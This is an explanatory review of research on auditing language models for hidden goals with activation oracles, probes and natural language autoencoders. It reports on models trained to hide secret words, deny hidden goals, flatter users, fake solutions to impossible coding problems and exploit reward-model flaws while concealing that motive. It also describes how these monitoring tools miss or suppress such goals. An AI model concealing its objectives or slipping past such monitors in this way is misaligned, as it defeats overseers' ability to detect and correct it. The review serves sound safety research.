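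On the prompts in this test, the models mostly refused, and a refusal contains no information about the word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a Taboo model can refuse without representing the word internally. The activations would then contain the word only some of the time, and no decoder could do very well. The score also depended heavily on which activations the oracle received. An oracle trained only on LatentQA's data rose from 4.4% to 21.6% when it received only the activation at the start of the assistant's turn instead of the whole sequence. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which choice is better.

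In another test, more relevant to objectives, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, mixed half and half with ordinary chat. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same request, for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the difference in activations. An AI investigator then used the oracle's answers to work out what the fine-tuning had been about.

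It averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier tool for comparing models. A score of 2 means identifying the subject matter without noticing that anything was wrong with the advice. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that higher scores were possible, because only one of the six models misbehaved much outside its subject. Still, an overseer who got a result like this for the medical model would learn that it had been trained on medicine.

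### Answering from the text alone

If text inversion can explain a decoder's success, a model that reads the text should do as well. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran that comparison on two older decoders, LatentQA and Patchscopes. Patchscopes inserts activations into a model that hasn't been trained to interpret them. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and came from a benchmark that earlier papers had used to show that these decoders work. For the text-only comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the subject model the original text and the question.

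| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

So the benchmark couldn't show that the decoders had extracted anything beyond the input. To check that the input could be recovered, Li and colleagues then trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the activations at layer 15. When an ordinary Llama answered the benchmark questions from these reconstructions, it again averaged 64%. Text inversion is therefore accurate enough to account for the LatentQA decoder's whole score, though this doesn't prove that the decoder works by reconstructing text.

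### Facts about people who do not exist

A fair test needs a fact that is stored in the subject model but not in the text or the decoder. For PersonaQA, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a subject model on biographies of imaginary people. They then gave it a prompt containing only a person's name and asked the decoder about that person's country, favourite food and so on. Text inversion can recover only the name from this prompt.

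In the first version of the dataset, people's details suited their names. Someone called Ahmed Hassan, for example, might come from Egypt. The LatentQA decoder got the country right 72% of the time. When Li and colleagues shuffled the details among the people, its accuracy on countries fell to 3%. In a version with invented foods, countries and games, its accuracy was zero on every question.

When the decoder was given activations from a subject model that had learned the shuffled biographies, it produced the original, stereotypical details more often than the ones the subject model had learned, because it was guessing from the name.

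Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, training the decoder on the invented world but not the subject model. A decoder that used only information from the subject model should have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so luck accounts for part of the score, but even the lucky guesses had to come from the decoder's own training.

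Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled version, with 100 people, and their oracles did better. The oracles for open models averaged about 14% accuracy, compared with 5% for copies with no oracle training. Often only three to five people shared a given detail, so always giving the same answer would be right about 3–5% of the time. The open oracles therefore got some information that was in neither the text nor their own general knowledge. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although for that model every mix of training data did about equally well.

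The oracle was right about one time in seven, but it is unclear how much information about the people the activations contained. The subject models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which is close to chance. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the activations may not represent the biographies very robustly.

An oracle can also combine true information into a conclusion that the subject model never drew. In a summary of the work, Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several details about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained on questions about demographics might make that inference itself. The medical model's activations might likewise represent that a conversation looks graded and that the reply is reassuring. An oracle could infer a motive from those two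 facts, and a control that checks only whether the answer depends on the activations would not catch the mistake.

### The same words over different internal states

Models with implanted secrets may be unusually easy to read, so *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released oracles on ordinary reasoning by Qwen3-32B. Text inversion couldn't solve three of the tasks.

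The cleanest test used pairs of puzzles. For example, one prompt gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the other gave only the floor area, so the model lacked a fact it needed. Jakkli and colleagues collected 54 neutral fragments from solutions to the complete puzzles, such as "That means we only need to", and spliced them into solutions to the incomplete ones. The oracle then received activations for the same words in both situations and had to judge whether the model was missing information.

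| Puzzle | Source of the fragment | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own solution | 59% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete puzzle's solution | 57% |
| Incomplete | The model's own solution | 78% |

The oracle's judgement followed the words. It gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases when only the situation changed (the first two rows), but the rate moved by 21 points when the same puzzle was worded differently (the last two rows). The oracle also failed to identify what was missing in any of the spliced cases, and everything it reported as missing from the complete puzzles was made up.

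This is strong evidence against the oracle on this task, but nobody trained a probe to check that the activations on those few words distinguished the two situations. They may not have, because a model can lack a fact without representing that lack at every token.

In another setting, a decoder could distinguish between models whose words were identical. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used two model organisms that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though one of them is lying. The probe was trained on a large collection of other falsehoods, mostly statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation. It separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. (This is the ranking score from the Alice and Bob experiments, on which guessing gives 0.5.) At a threshold set beforehand, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of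 the honest denials.

That result is encouraging for an overseer, who could ask the medical model whether it aims at its score and run the probe on the answer. But the probe only detects that a statement is false, so someone still has to think of the goal and ask about it. An oracle is attractive because it might name a goal nobody had thought of.

Jakkli and colleagues' second task was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They used moral dilemmas on which Qwen reliably switched its answer when the prompt hinted at the user's preference. Qwen's written reasoning justified the new answer and never mentioned the hint. On ten prompts with a hint and ten without, the oracle told the replies apart with an AUC of 0.60 when it had activations from the whole reply, though their summary of results lists about 0.55. A probe reached 0.77, but they tested it on its training examples,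 so that figure is probably too high. With only twenty prompts, an AUC of 0.60 is consistent with either guessing or a moderately useful detector.

In their third task, arithmetic, the oracle had to name the number Qwen was about to give. It usually answered "10" or "12", even when the right answer was 138 or −8,369. Some of the problems may have been too hard for Qwen to do without writing out the steps, but the oracle failed in the same way on 1 + 1.

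When the oracle succeeded, it was hard to rule out text inversion. Jakkli and colleagues took cases where the oracle had correctly explained why Qwen stopped to reconsider its reasoning. They edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, but kept the words whose activations the oracle read the same. The oracle's explanation changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but in all eight it repeated a keyword that appeared just before those words. In one edit, Qwen checked 17 × 23 by its last digit instead of by algebra. The oracle mentioned the last digit, but the phrase "units digit" came right before the passage it was reading.

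Many other answers were too vague to be wrong, and the specific ones could be very wrong. Nearly half of one set of answers were generic statements, such as that the model was unsure of its calculation. For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

### Answers without any activations

Qwen has information about several events that Chinese law keeps out of public discussion, but it tends to evade questions about them or misstate the facts. Detecting this looked like a good use for an oracle. Jakkli and colleagues took Qwen's activations on prompts about three of these topics, including Tiananmen Square in 1989, and asked the oracle whether the model was hiding anything.

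The oracle detected censorship in five of nine attempts when given activations and in seven of nine when given none. An ordinary Qwen given the text of the conversation detected it in five. The oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen, so it already contained the facts, and training it to answer questions frankly seems to have weakened the censorship.

The nine attempts show that the oracle could reach the right answer without the activations, just as some brain-to-text decoders scored as well on noise as on brain recordings. They are too few to show that removing the activations helps. A later version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

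### A signal too faint to show in the text

The oracle did very well at detecting an added concept that barely affected the model's text. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for pirates to Qwen's activations at different strengths. At a strength of 0.5, Qwen's reply to a friendly question began "Ahoy, matey!" At 0.15, the reply was almost the same as without the vector, and a language model that read it detected no change, but the oracle described Qwen as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea".

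Here an oracle reported a state that had barely affected the output, before anyone could have seen it in the text. Overseers want a tool that can do this. The Predictive Concept Decoder had some similar success with injected concepts.

However, LatentQA's training data includes instructions to be a pirate, so the oracle may have been trained on very similar examples, which would make the test easier. The test is worth repeating with a concept that the training data lacks.

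Jakkli and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning a model on a narrow trait may work much like adding a constant vector. If so, oracles could do well on model organisms for the same reason they do well on faint steering. Their success might not carry over to a goal that developed during ordinary training and is active only in certain conversations.

### An oracle that answers "No" by default

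Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, replied that some of these failures came from the scoring. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the activations. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. When Bauer and colleagues instead compared the scores the oracle gave to the tokens "Yes" and "No", ignoring its written answer, its AUC was 0.83.

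Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 20% for every honest reply and 40% for every sycophantic one. It answers "No" every time, so if half the replies are sycophantic, its accuracy is 50%. But its AUC is 1, because every sycophantic reply gets a higher probability than every honest one. The oracle's probabilities distinguish the two kinds of reply, but they are badly calibrated and too low on sycophantic replies for it to answer "Yes".

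A post also titled *building better activation oracles* adds that a small change of wording, such as asking whether a reply is "somewhat" sycophantic, can move accuracy by 20 percentage points, while AUC is much more stable.

This is a good argument for scoring oracles by AUC, but it may not explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUC for sycophancy. The explanation works if they computed AUC from the oracle's written answers, since an oracle that always writes "No" would then score 0.5 regardless of how much information it has. The same default answer could have hidden small differences in the puzzle experiment.

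An AUC of 0.83 also doesn't show that the oracle detected a motive. In Jakkli and colleagues' design, every sycophantic reply followed a prompt containing a hint, and no other reply did, so an oracle that only recovered the hint from later activations would score very well. To distinguish detecting a motive from recovering the hint, researchers would have to include prompts where the hint was present but Qwen gave the answer it would have given anyway.

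Results from Bauer and colleagues suggest that a test can also understate how well an oracle performs if it supplies only a few words' worth of activations. Asked why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It matched Qwen3-8B given the full text when it had about 20 activations, and did better with 50.

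### Better questions to learn from

They also blamed the training data. LatentQA's questions are about details of a complicated prompt, and the activations may no longer contain those details. When they don't, the oracle can lower its training loss only by guessing, so this training could well teach it to hallucinate.

Their replacement starts from the subject model's own written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the reasoning into an earlier and a later part and writes a question about the later part. The question should be hard to answer from the earlier part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, if Qwen is halfway through a calculation, the question might be about the check it is about to make. This rewards the oracle for finding something the subject model has prepared but not yet written down.

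To measure the effect, Bauer and colleagues assembled AObench, a set of tests that includes versions of Taboo, the sycophancy task and the puzzles with missing information. Swapping the question data alone raised the average chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.310. They also replaced the web pages in the nearby-text task with the subject model's own reasoning. In addition, they supplied activations from five neighbouring layers and doubled the strength at which these were added. All the changes together raised the score to 0.435.

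One AObench test also uses identical words in different contexts, and Bauer and colleagues report a substantial improvement on it. This gain is the most relevant because an oracle can't achieve it by recovering the words. The new oracle was still often vague, though its specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate often.

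Bauer and colleagues found that oracles got steadily better at predicting nearby text as training continued, but they warn that the improvement may come from surface statistics and not carry over to the other tests. When they trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles regularly matched a linear probe but never clearly beat one.

They also once trained a model on the same questions with the preceding text in place of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison early in the project and don't regard it as strong evidence, but the result has a simple explanation. The text-reading model is a copy of the subject model, so it computes much the same activations from the text.

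That explanation fails when the two models differ, because a base model can read every word of a conversation without computing a fine-tuned model's goal. In audits of fine-tuned models, oracles therefore have the greatest potential advantage over reading the text.

### Which answers to believe

An auditor gets many answers from an oracle and has to decide which to take seriously. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues queried an oracle five times at every token of 50 prompts and gave an AI investigator access to the results. On models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, the oracle was one of the two best tools that use a model's internals, improving on plain conversation for 8 of the 14 behaviours. But the best tool of any kind had another model write many different openings for the subject model to continue. With that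 tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 58.0% of runs across all the models, compared with 35.5% for conversation alone. Investigators often failed to use good evidence because they couldn't separate it from noise.

Bauer and colleagues suggest filtering the oracle's answers by agreement. The auditor asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the oracle's word choice, and accepts an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. They tested this on Taboo, in a set-up where the oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time without the filter. The filter kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of the answers it kept were correct (the precision).

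Out of 1,000 questions, the oracle would answer about 466 correctly. The filter would keep 194 answers, of which about 183 would be right and 11 wrong, and would discard about 280 correct ones. This may still suit an auditor with thousands of activations to ask about, because one reliable answer is more useful than several unreliable ones.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested agreement more thoroughly, with 20 samples per question and four oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters. For free-text answers, the share of samples that agreed was the best guide to how likely the answer was to be right. Five secret words with known answers were enough to set the right amount of randomness in sampling. The oracle's ratings of its own confidence, from 0 to 100, were useless. In one pair of samples for the secret word "blue", the oracle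 rated its confidence at 100 for both a right answer and a wrong one, while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

Accuracy rose further, more than doubling on one oracle, when Torrielli and colleagues listed the 20 possible words and compared the probabilities that the oracle gave to each. In free text, a generic word such as "secret" had taken probability from the right answer. An overseer could compare candidate goals for the medical model this way, such as the patient's recovery, a high score or the company's legal safety, but the method will still select a goal from the list if the real one isn't on it.

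Agreement between samples can mislead too, because an oracle can give the same answer repeatedly for reasons unrelated to the subject model. The oracle that answered "10" or "12" to almost every sum might well give the same answer in most samples. This is a minor problem on Taboo, because an oracle is unlikely to favour "moon" over "gold" without the activations. It could be serious for goals, because an oracle may tend to report some of them whatever activations it receives. Even if nine out of ten samples report that the medical model has the goal of getting a high score, the overseer still needs the control with activations from a model that lacks the goal.

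## Oracles trained on the model that hides the secret

An overseer who wants to check an oracle's report against a model that lacks the goal may not have such a model. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests on secret-keeping models by training their oracles on the ordinary model from which the secret-keepers were made. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Organism Lottery* that many real frontier models have no natural reference model. The medical model may not have one either if its score-seeking grew gradually. Without a reference model, the decoder has to learn from the suspect model's own activations.

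Two studies found that oracles do worse when they are trained on the model that hides the secret, even though this training uses activations from the same model they will later have to read.

### Five secret words

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* studies copies of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to play Taboo with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative subjects give clues without writing the word, and strict subjects also learned to refuse when someone tries to extract it. Each kind has two versions, one trained only on Taboo conversations and one on an equal mix of Taboo and ordinary chat.

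They then trained three kinds of oracle. A clean oracle learned from the activations of unmodified Qwen3-8B. A same-secret oracle learned from the activations of a subject hiding the word the oracle would later have to name, and an other-secret oracle learned from those of a subject hiding one of the other four words. According to the paper, every oracle started from ordinary Qwen3-8B and had the same training questions, so only the activations differed.

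In the test, each oracle received activations from a subject's reply and had to name the secret word. For cooperative subjects trained only on Taboo, the average success rates over the five words were:

| What the subject was doing | Clean oracle | Other-secret oracle | Same-secret oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Responding to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
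| Thinking about the word without revealing it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed neutral reply | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neutral replies, such as "I understand," contain no clue to the word, so the clean oracle's 68% is good evidence that an oracle can read a secret from activations without recovering it from the text. Oracles trained on any secret-keeper nearly lost this ability, even for words that did not appear in their training. When the reply was a hint, an oracle could also have guessed the word from the clues in the text, which may be why the other-secret oracles did so much better on hints.

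The blind spot is therefore partly general, but it is deepest for the word in the oracle's own training. The researchers also tested a subject that hid both "leaf" and "moon". When it gave hints, the oracles assigned these average probabilities to the two words:

| Oracle | "Leaf" | "Moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0% | 32.0% |
| Trained on the leaf subject | 1.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on the moon subject | 6.9% | 14.3% |

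Compared with the clean oracle, each of the other two lost the larger proportion on its own word. (The paper goes further and states that the moon oracle gave "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", which these figures contradict.)

With hints, the effect was much weaker for other subjects. For cooperative subjects whose training included ordinary chat, same-secret oracles named the word from hints 66% of the time, versus 73% for other-secret oracles and 78% for clean ones. The gap remained large with neutral replies, where the rates were 15%, 33% and 84% respectively. For strict subjects trained only on Taboo, the rates on hints were 37%, 39% and 44%, too close to show that sharing the secret mattered much. When someone demanded the word from these subjects, even the clean oracle never named it, perhaps because a model can refuse without representing the word.

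### What happens inside the failing oracle

A same-secret oracle could fail because it never extracts the word from the activations, or because it extracts the word but doesn't write it. To look for the word inside the oracles, the researchers trained linear probes on the oracles' own activations to tell the five secrets apart. At layer 33 of 36, near the output, a probe on the leaf oracle was 93.0% accurate on hints, and a probe on the clean oracle was 94.3% accurate. Guessing would be 20% accurate.

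They then applied the model's final scoring step to the same layer. When the subject was hiding "leaf", the word typically ranked about third among some 152,000 possible tokens in the clean oracle and about 8,800th in the leaf oracle. The oracles differed little in the early layers, but a gap appeared around the middle and grew sharply towards the output. The researchers conclude that the leaf oracle contains the word but suppresses it before producing an answer.

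The probes are weaker evidence for this than they look. Only two subjects hid each word, and examples from both could appear in the probe's training and test data, so the probe could have learned to recognise the subjects instead of their secrets. The paper gives the same warning about similar probes on the subjects. The probes also averaged over the tokens of the oracle's own answer, which could include characteristic wrong guesses. According to the paper's appendix, the subject's activations enter the oracle at layer 18, but the probes were already about 98% accurate at layer 4. If that is right, the probes at layer 4 must have relied on something other than those activations, such as the words the oracle had written.

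Altering the oracle gives better evidence. Training had added a small update to the weights of each layer, and the researchers removed these updates from six layers at a time. Removing the updates to layers 18–23 raised the average probability of the secret word from about 23% to 47%, still below the clean oracle's 67% or so. Removing them from the first six layers reduced the probability almost to zero, so the improvement depends on which updates are removed. The rest of the oracle could evidently extract the word, and some of the middle-layer updates were suppressing it. But the experiment used only 20 replies for each word, and it doesn't identify the computation responsible for the suppression.

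An oracle in this state does not reliably look unsure. In one comparison on the leaf subject, the clean oracle gave its top answer a probability of 80% and "leaf" 63%, while the leaf oracle gave its top answer 86% and "leaf" only 28%. Across all the strict subjects, same-secret oracles were far less uncertain on hints than the clean oracle (1.3 bits against 5.5). For cooperative subjects they were more uncertain (4.5 bits against 2.7), but so were the other-secret oracles, so higher uncertainty would not reveal which word an oracle was missing.

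Confident errors also weaken the filter that accepts an answer when at least eight of ten samples agree. A wrong answer sampled with 86% probability would pass about 85% of the time.

### Italian food and submarines

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same kind of blind spot in models that weren't trained to keep secrets. They used two groups of small models from Szablewski et al., a paper by the same five researchers. One group favours Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and the other mentions submarines in any military context. Each group contains seven versions of OLMo-2-1B, each trained differently but adjusted to show the behaviour about equally often.

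Fornasiere and colleagues trained one oracle on an Italian-food model, one on a submarine model and one on an earlier OLMo checkpoint with neither behaviour. They collected activations from all the models on prompts unrelated to either topic. An AI investigator that didn't know the behaviour then tried to work it out from each oracle's answers.

The Italian-food oracle was consistently worse than the other two at exposing the preference for Italian food, regardless of how the audited model had been trained. The submarine oracle exposed it about as well as the clean one did. On the submarine models, the submarine oracle did worse and the Italian-food oracle did about as well as the clean one. The pattern held both when the oracle received a model's activations and when it received the difference between those activations and the activations of the model it had been trained on. When the experiment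 was repeated on Taboo models built from Gemma-2-9B, oracles again did much worse on the model they had been trained on, and they tended to do somewhat worse than a clean oracle on the other Taboo models too.

Their explanation starts by splitting the activation for a text x into three parts:

h(x) = m + q(x) + d(x)

Here m is the model's average activation, d(x) is the part specific to the text, and q(x) comes from the preference for Italian food. The preference is stronger when the text is about food but is present to some degree throughout the oracle's training. The training questions are about the text, for instance whether a film review is negative, and no correct answer depends on q(x). An oracle that mentioned pasta when asked about the review would be marked wrong, so the oracle learns to leave q(x) out of its answers, as it does m. A clean oracle was never trained to leave out q(x),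 so in an audit it can describe q(x) like any other content.

As argued earlier, training does not reward a decoder for reporting a goal that never varies. If the goal is also irrelevant to every training question, mentioning it raises the loss, so the decoder is trained to leave it out.

The results with secret words fit the same account. Each oracle trained on a million unrelated examples in which the subject might carry traces of its word, but the secret never made that word the answer. Oracles trained on other secret-keepers would also learn to ignore whatever all secret-keepers have in common, which could explain why their performance collapsed on neutral replies. Ordinary chat in a subject's training weakened the blind spot, as expected if it makes the secret less constantly active.

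Alternatively, an oracle copied from a secretive model may inherit its secrecy. This could have contributed to the Gemma results, because Fornasiere and colleagues built each oracle from the model that supplied its activations. It can't explain the Qwen results if those oracles all started from the ordinary model. It also doesn't fit the food models, because we would expect a copy of a model that prefers Italian food to mention Italian food too often.

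The two studies agree on what the oracle learns, but the mechanisms they propose may differ. Fornasiere and colleagues offer their account as an intuition and did not examine the oracles' internals. An oracle that ignores q(x) might never extract it, whereas the Qwen experiments suggest that the oracle extracts the word and suppresses it later. Training scores only the answer, so it does not distinguish between the two.

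### Finding a secret without reporting it

When an oracle relies on text inversion or confabulates, it makes a claim that the overseer can check by removing or replacing the activations and seeing whether the oracle still makes it. Here the oracle can extract the hidden information from the activations, but the overseer sees only a confident answer about something else, so those controls can't reveal what the oracle has left out.

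Testing the oracle on a planted secret might not reveal this problem either. Suppose the medical model's developers train an oracle on it, then plant a second, harmless secret in a copy of the model to test the oracle. The oracle might find the planted secret, much as the leaf oracle still often found "moon" in the model that hid both words. The developers would then conclude that the oracle works, even though it had learned not to report the goal that was present throughout its training.

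The same danger applies to a shared oracle. Developers like to train one oracle and reuse it to audit many later versions of a model, because this saves money. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if the original model already has the unwanted behaviour, every one of those audits may miss it.

It is uncertain how often this would happen with a real hidden objective. The internal analysis covers one model, Qwen3-8B, and five common nouns. The Gemma and OLMo results make it less likely that the blind spot is peculiar to Qwen, but the OLMo models have only about a billion parameters. Fornasiere and colleagues also describe their design as a worst case, since the models they trained on already showed the behaviour fully. Planted behaviours may be easier or harder for any oracle to read than natural ones. When Szablewski and colleagues transferred behaviours to a different model by training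 it on the first model's outputs, the average success of activation-oracle audits fell from 41.1% to 16.3%, although the behaviour was about as frequent.

### Possible remedies

Neither study tested a remedy. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* proposes varying what oracles are trained to do, how they receive activations and how many different concepts are present during training. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend testing oracles on the same model they were trained from, and checking whether an oracle trained on an early checkpoint can audit a late one. Such an oracle would help with the medical model if the model's score-seeking was still weak at the early checkpoint, even if nobody knew exactly when it began.

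Another possibility is to use a decoder from a different model family, which would not share the suspect model's weights. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, one Qwen decoder could describe activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models, though a model's own decoder generally did better. The method still needs an adapter to translate each model's activations, and the Qwen results suggest that training on a suspect model's activations can be enough to create a blind spot.

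Overseers who already know what to look for can also use a linear probe as a cross-check. Hollinsworth and colleagues credit probes with immunity to collusion, and warn that an oracle may lack it because it shares so much machinery with the model it reads.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a tested remedy. The researchers made hundreds of copies of a model, each with a different known behaviour, and trained a single set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes any copy describe its own behaviour. The method addresses the same difficulty, though it doesn't feed activations to a separate decoder. Because the behaviour differs from copy to copy, the adapter can reduce its loss only by making each copy report its own behaviour.

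To test whether this also works for a behaviour the model had before the adapter was trained, they started from two models that already had one and never trained the adapter to report it. One model gave unduly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and the other faked solutions to impossible programming problems. Neither model admitted its behaviour without an adapter. With one, the models described their behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, respectively. When they added the behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%.

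Training on varied behaviours can therefore reveal a behaviour that never varied, but much less often than it reveals a new one. The adapters also report many behaviours that a model doesn't have, and Shenoy and colleagues found this especially pronounced on the model from which the adapter's training began. An overseer with no clean version of the medical model would have to pick out the occasional true report from these false ones.

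## Natural language autoencoders and a model trained to please its reward model

Training an oracle on questions can teach it to leave out anything the answers don't require. A natural language autoencoder instead learns to describe an activation in words, and is rewarded when a second model can rebuild the activation from that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who published the method at Anthropic in May 2026, tested it on a model organism whose goal was to do whatever its grader scores highly, much like the goal an overseer might fear in the medical model.

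### One motive behind 52 habits

Marks and colleagues (2025) built the organism for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Its grader is a reward model, a model trained to predict which replies people prefer. Real reward models have flaws, and they invented 52 more, including scoring recipes higher for containing chocolate and replies lower for advising people to see a doctor. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents they had written about a fictitious University of Oxford study that found these biases in all reward models.

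Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 biases it had read about, leaving the other five as a test. The model also exploited biases that this training had never reinforced. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain that, but learning to please reward models would, so the model had apparently learned that goal as well as the habits.

The researchers also trained the model to hide this goal. One of the invented biases gives it a reason to do so, because reward models supposedly give very low scores to replies that admit to flaws in a model's training. Anyone can therefore notice habits like the chocolate in ordinary conversation, but not the motive that connects them.

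Four teams of researchers then audited the model without knowing its goal or how it had been trained. Three teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its goal, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the goal.

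Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that access to the training data was crucial. Even a sparse autoencoder may have worked mainly as a search tool, leading auditors from an odd reply to the documents about the Oxford study. An overseer of the medical model may have no such document to find, because ordinary reinforcement learning could produce score-seeking without any text describing it.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Four teams are also too few to give a reliable success rate. AI agents can start afresh on every run, so later studies have used them as auditors.

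### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, and both start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives a single activation h in place of a word and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

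loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers convert it to the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

Here m is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activations' average squared distance from m is 0.5 and the reconstructor's average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

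The reconstructor learns by regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to the best reconstructions. The loss doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to write these guesses and the reconstructor to read them, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer from moving too far from that starting point.

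The descriptions can raise a possibility that nobody had considered, because nobody has to ask a question to get them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model wrote any of it, as though the model had decided it was the user's first language. Researchers then searched the training data for a cause and found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies had not. If researchers had asked an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, it might have answered "yes" just because the question suggested it.

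### Which states are worth describing

A decoder trained on muscle force isn't trained to distinguish the neural states (2, 2) and (3, 1), but a reconstructor that returns (2, 2) when the real state is (3, 1) has a squared error of 2. Reconstruction therefore rewards the verbalizer for describing differences between states that output training ignores and output-trained dictionaries can drop.

How much it rewards them depends on how much they vary. Suppose the total variance of the activations is 1, and a goal adds a fixed vector of length c to a fraction p of them. If nothing else in the activations gives the goal away, describing it can raise the FVE by at most

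p(1 − p)c²

With c = 0.2, describing a goal that is active half the time adds 0.01 to the FVE. An autoencoder with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 0.3 unexplained, 30 times as much, so it could omit this goal entirely and still reach that score. Describing a goal that is active in one activation out of 10,000 adds only 0.000004. Describing one that is always active adds nothing, because the reconstructor can add the same vector every time without the description.

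*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on what happens to a statement that never varies. The researchers added a sentence declaring that Carthage must be destroyed to each of Claude's guesses, then trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on them. The verbalizer at first repeated the sentence in every description, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps.

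The sentence about Carthage was false, but training removed it only because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. If the medical model aims for a high score in every conversation, and this aim adds the same vector to every activation, training would remove a true sentence about the aim for the same reason.

There is another gap in what reconstruction rewards, which Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, illustrate with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). They scale activations and reconstructions to length 1, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do. The lowest average error the reconstructor can achieve is then

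2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. With no description, μ is (0, 0) and the error is 2. A description that narrows the choice to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) rules out half the possibilities, but their average is still (0, 0), so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer earns nothing for it.

The medical model's activations might shift in one direction when it expects its grader to approve and in the opposite direction when it expects the grader to disapprove. A description that mentioned the grader but not the expected verdict could then earn no reward, even though the overseer most needs the mention of a grader.

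To fix this, Lek and colleagues give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and have it remove the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6), it is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the partial description is then enough to tell which is right. On three open models, this method kept much of the gain in useful information from ordinary training and limited the growth in false statements.

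### Finding the motive without the documents

To test the method on the organism, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder on general text that included none of the documents about the Oxford study, and a sparse autoencoder on similar text for comparison. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original auditing game. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits.

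The win rates without training data come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers:

| What the auditor could search | Without a natural language autoencoder | With one |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | Under 3% | 12–15% |
| All the training data | Some success | More success |
| Only the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents | High success | No improvement |

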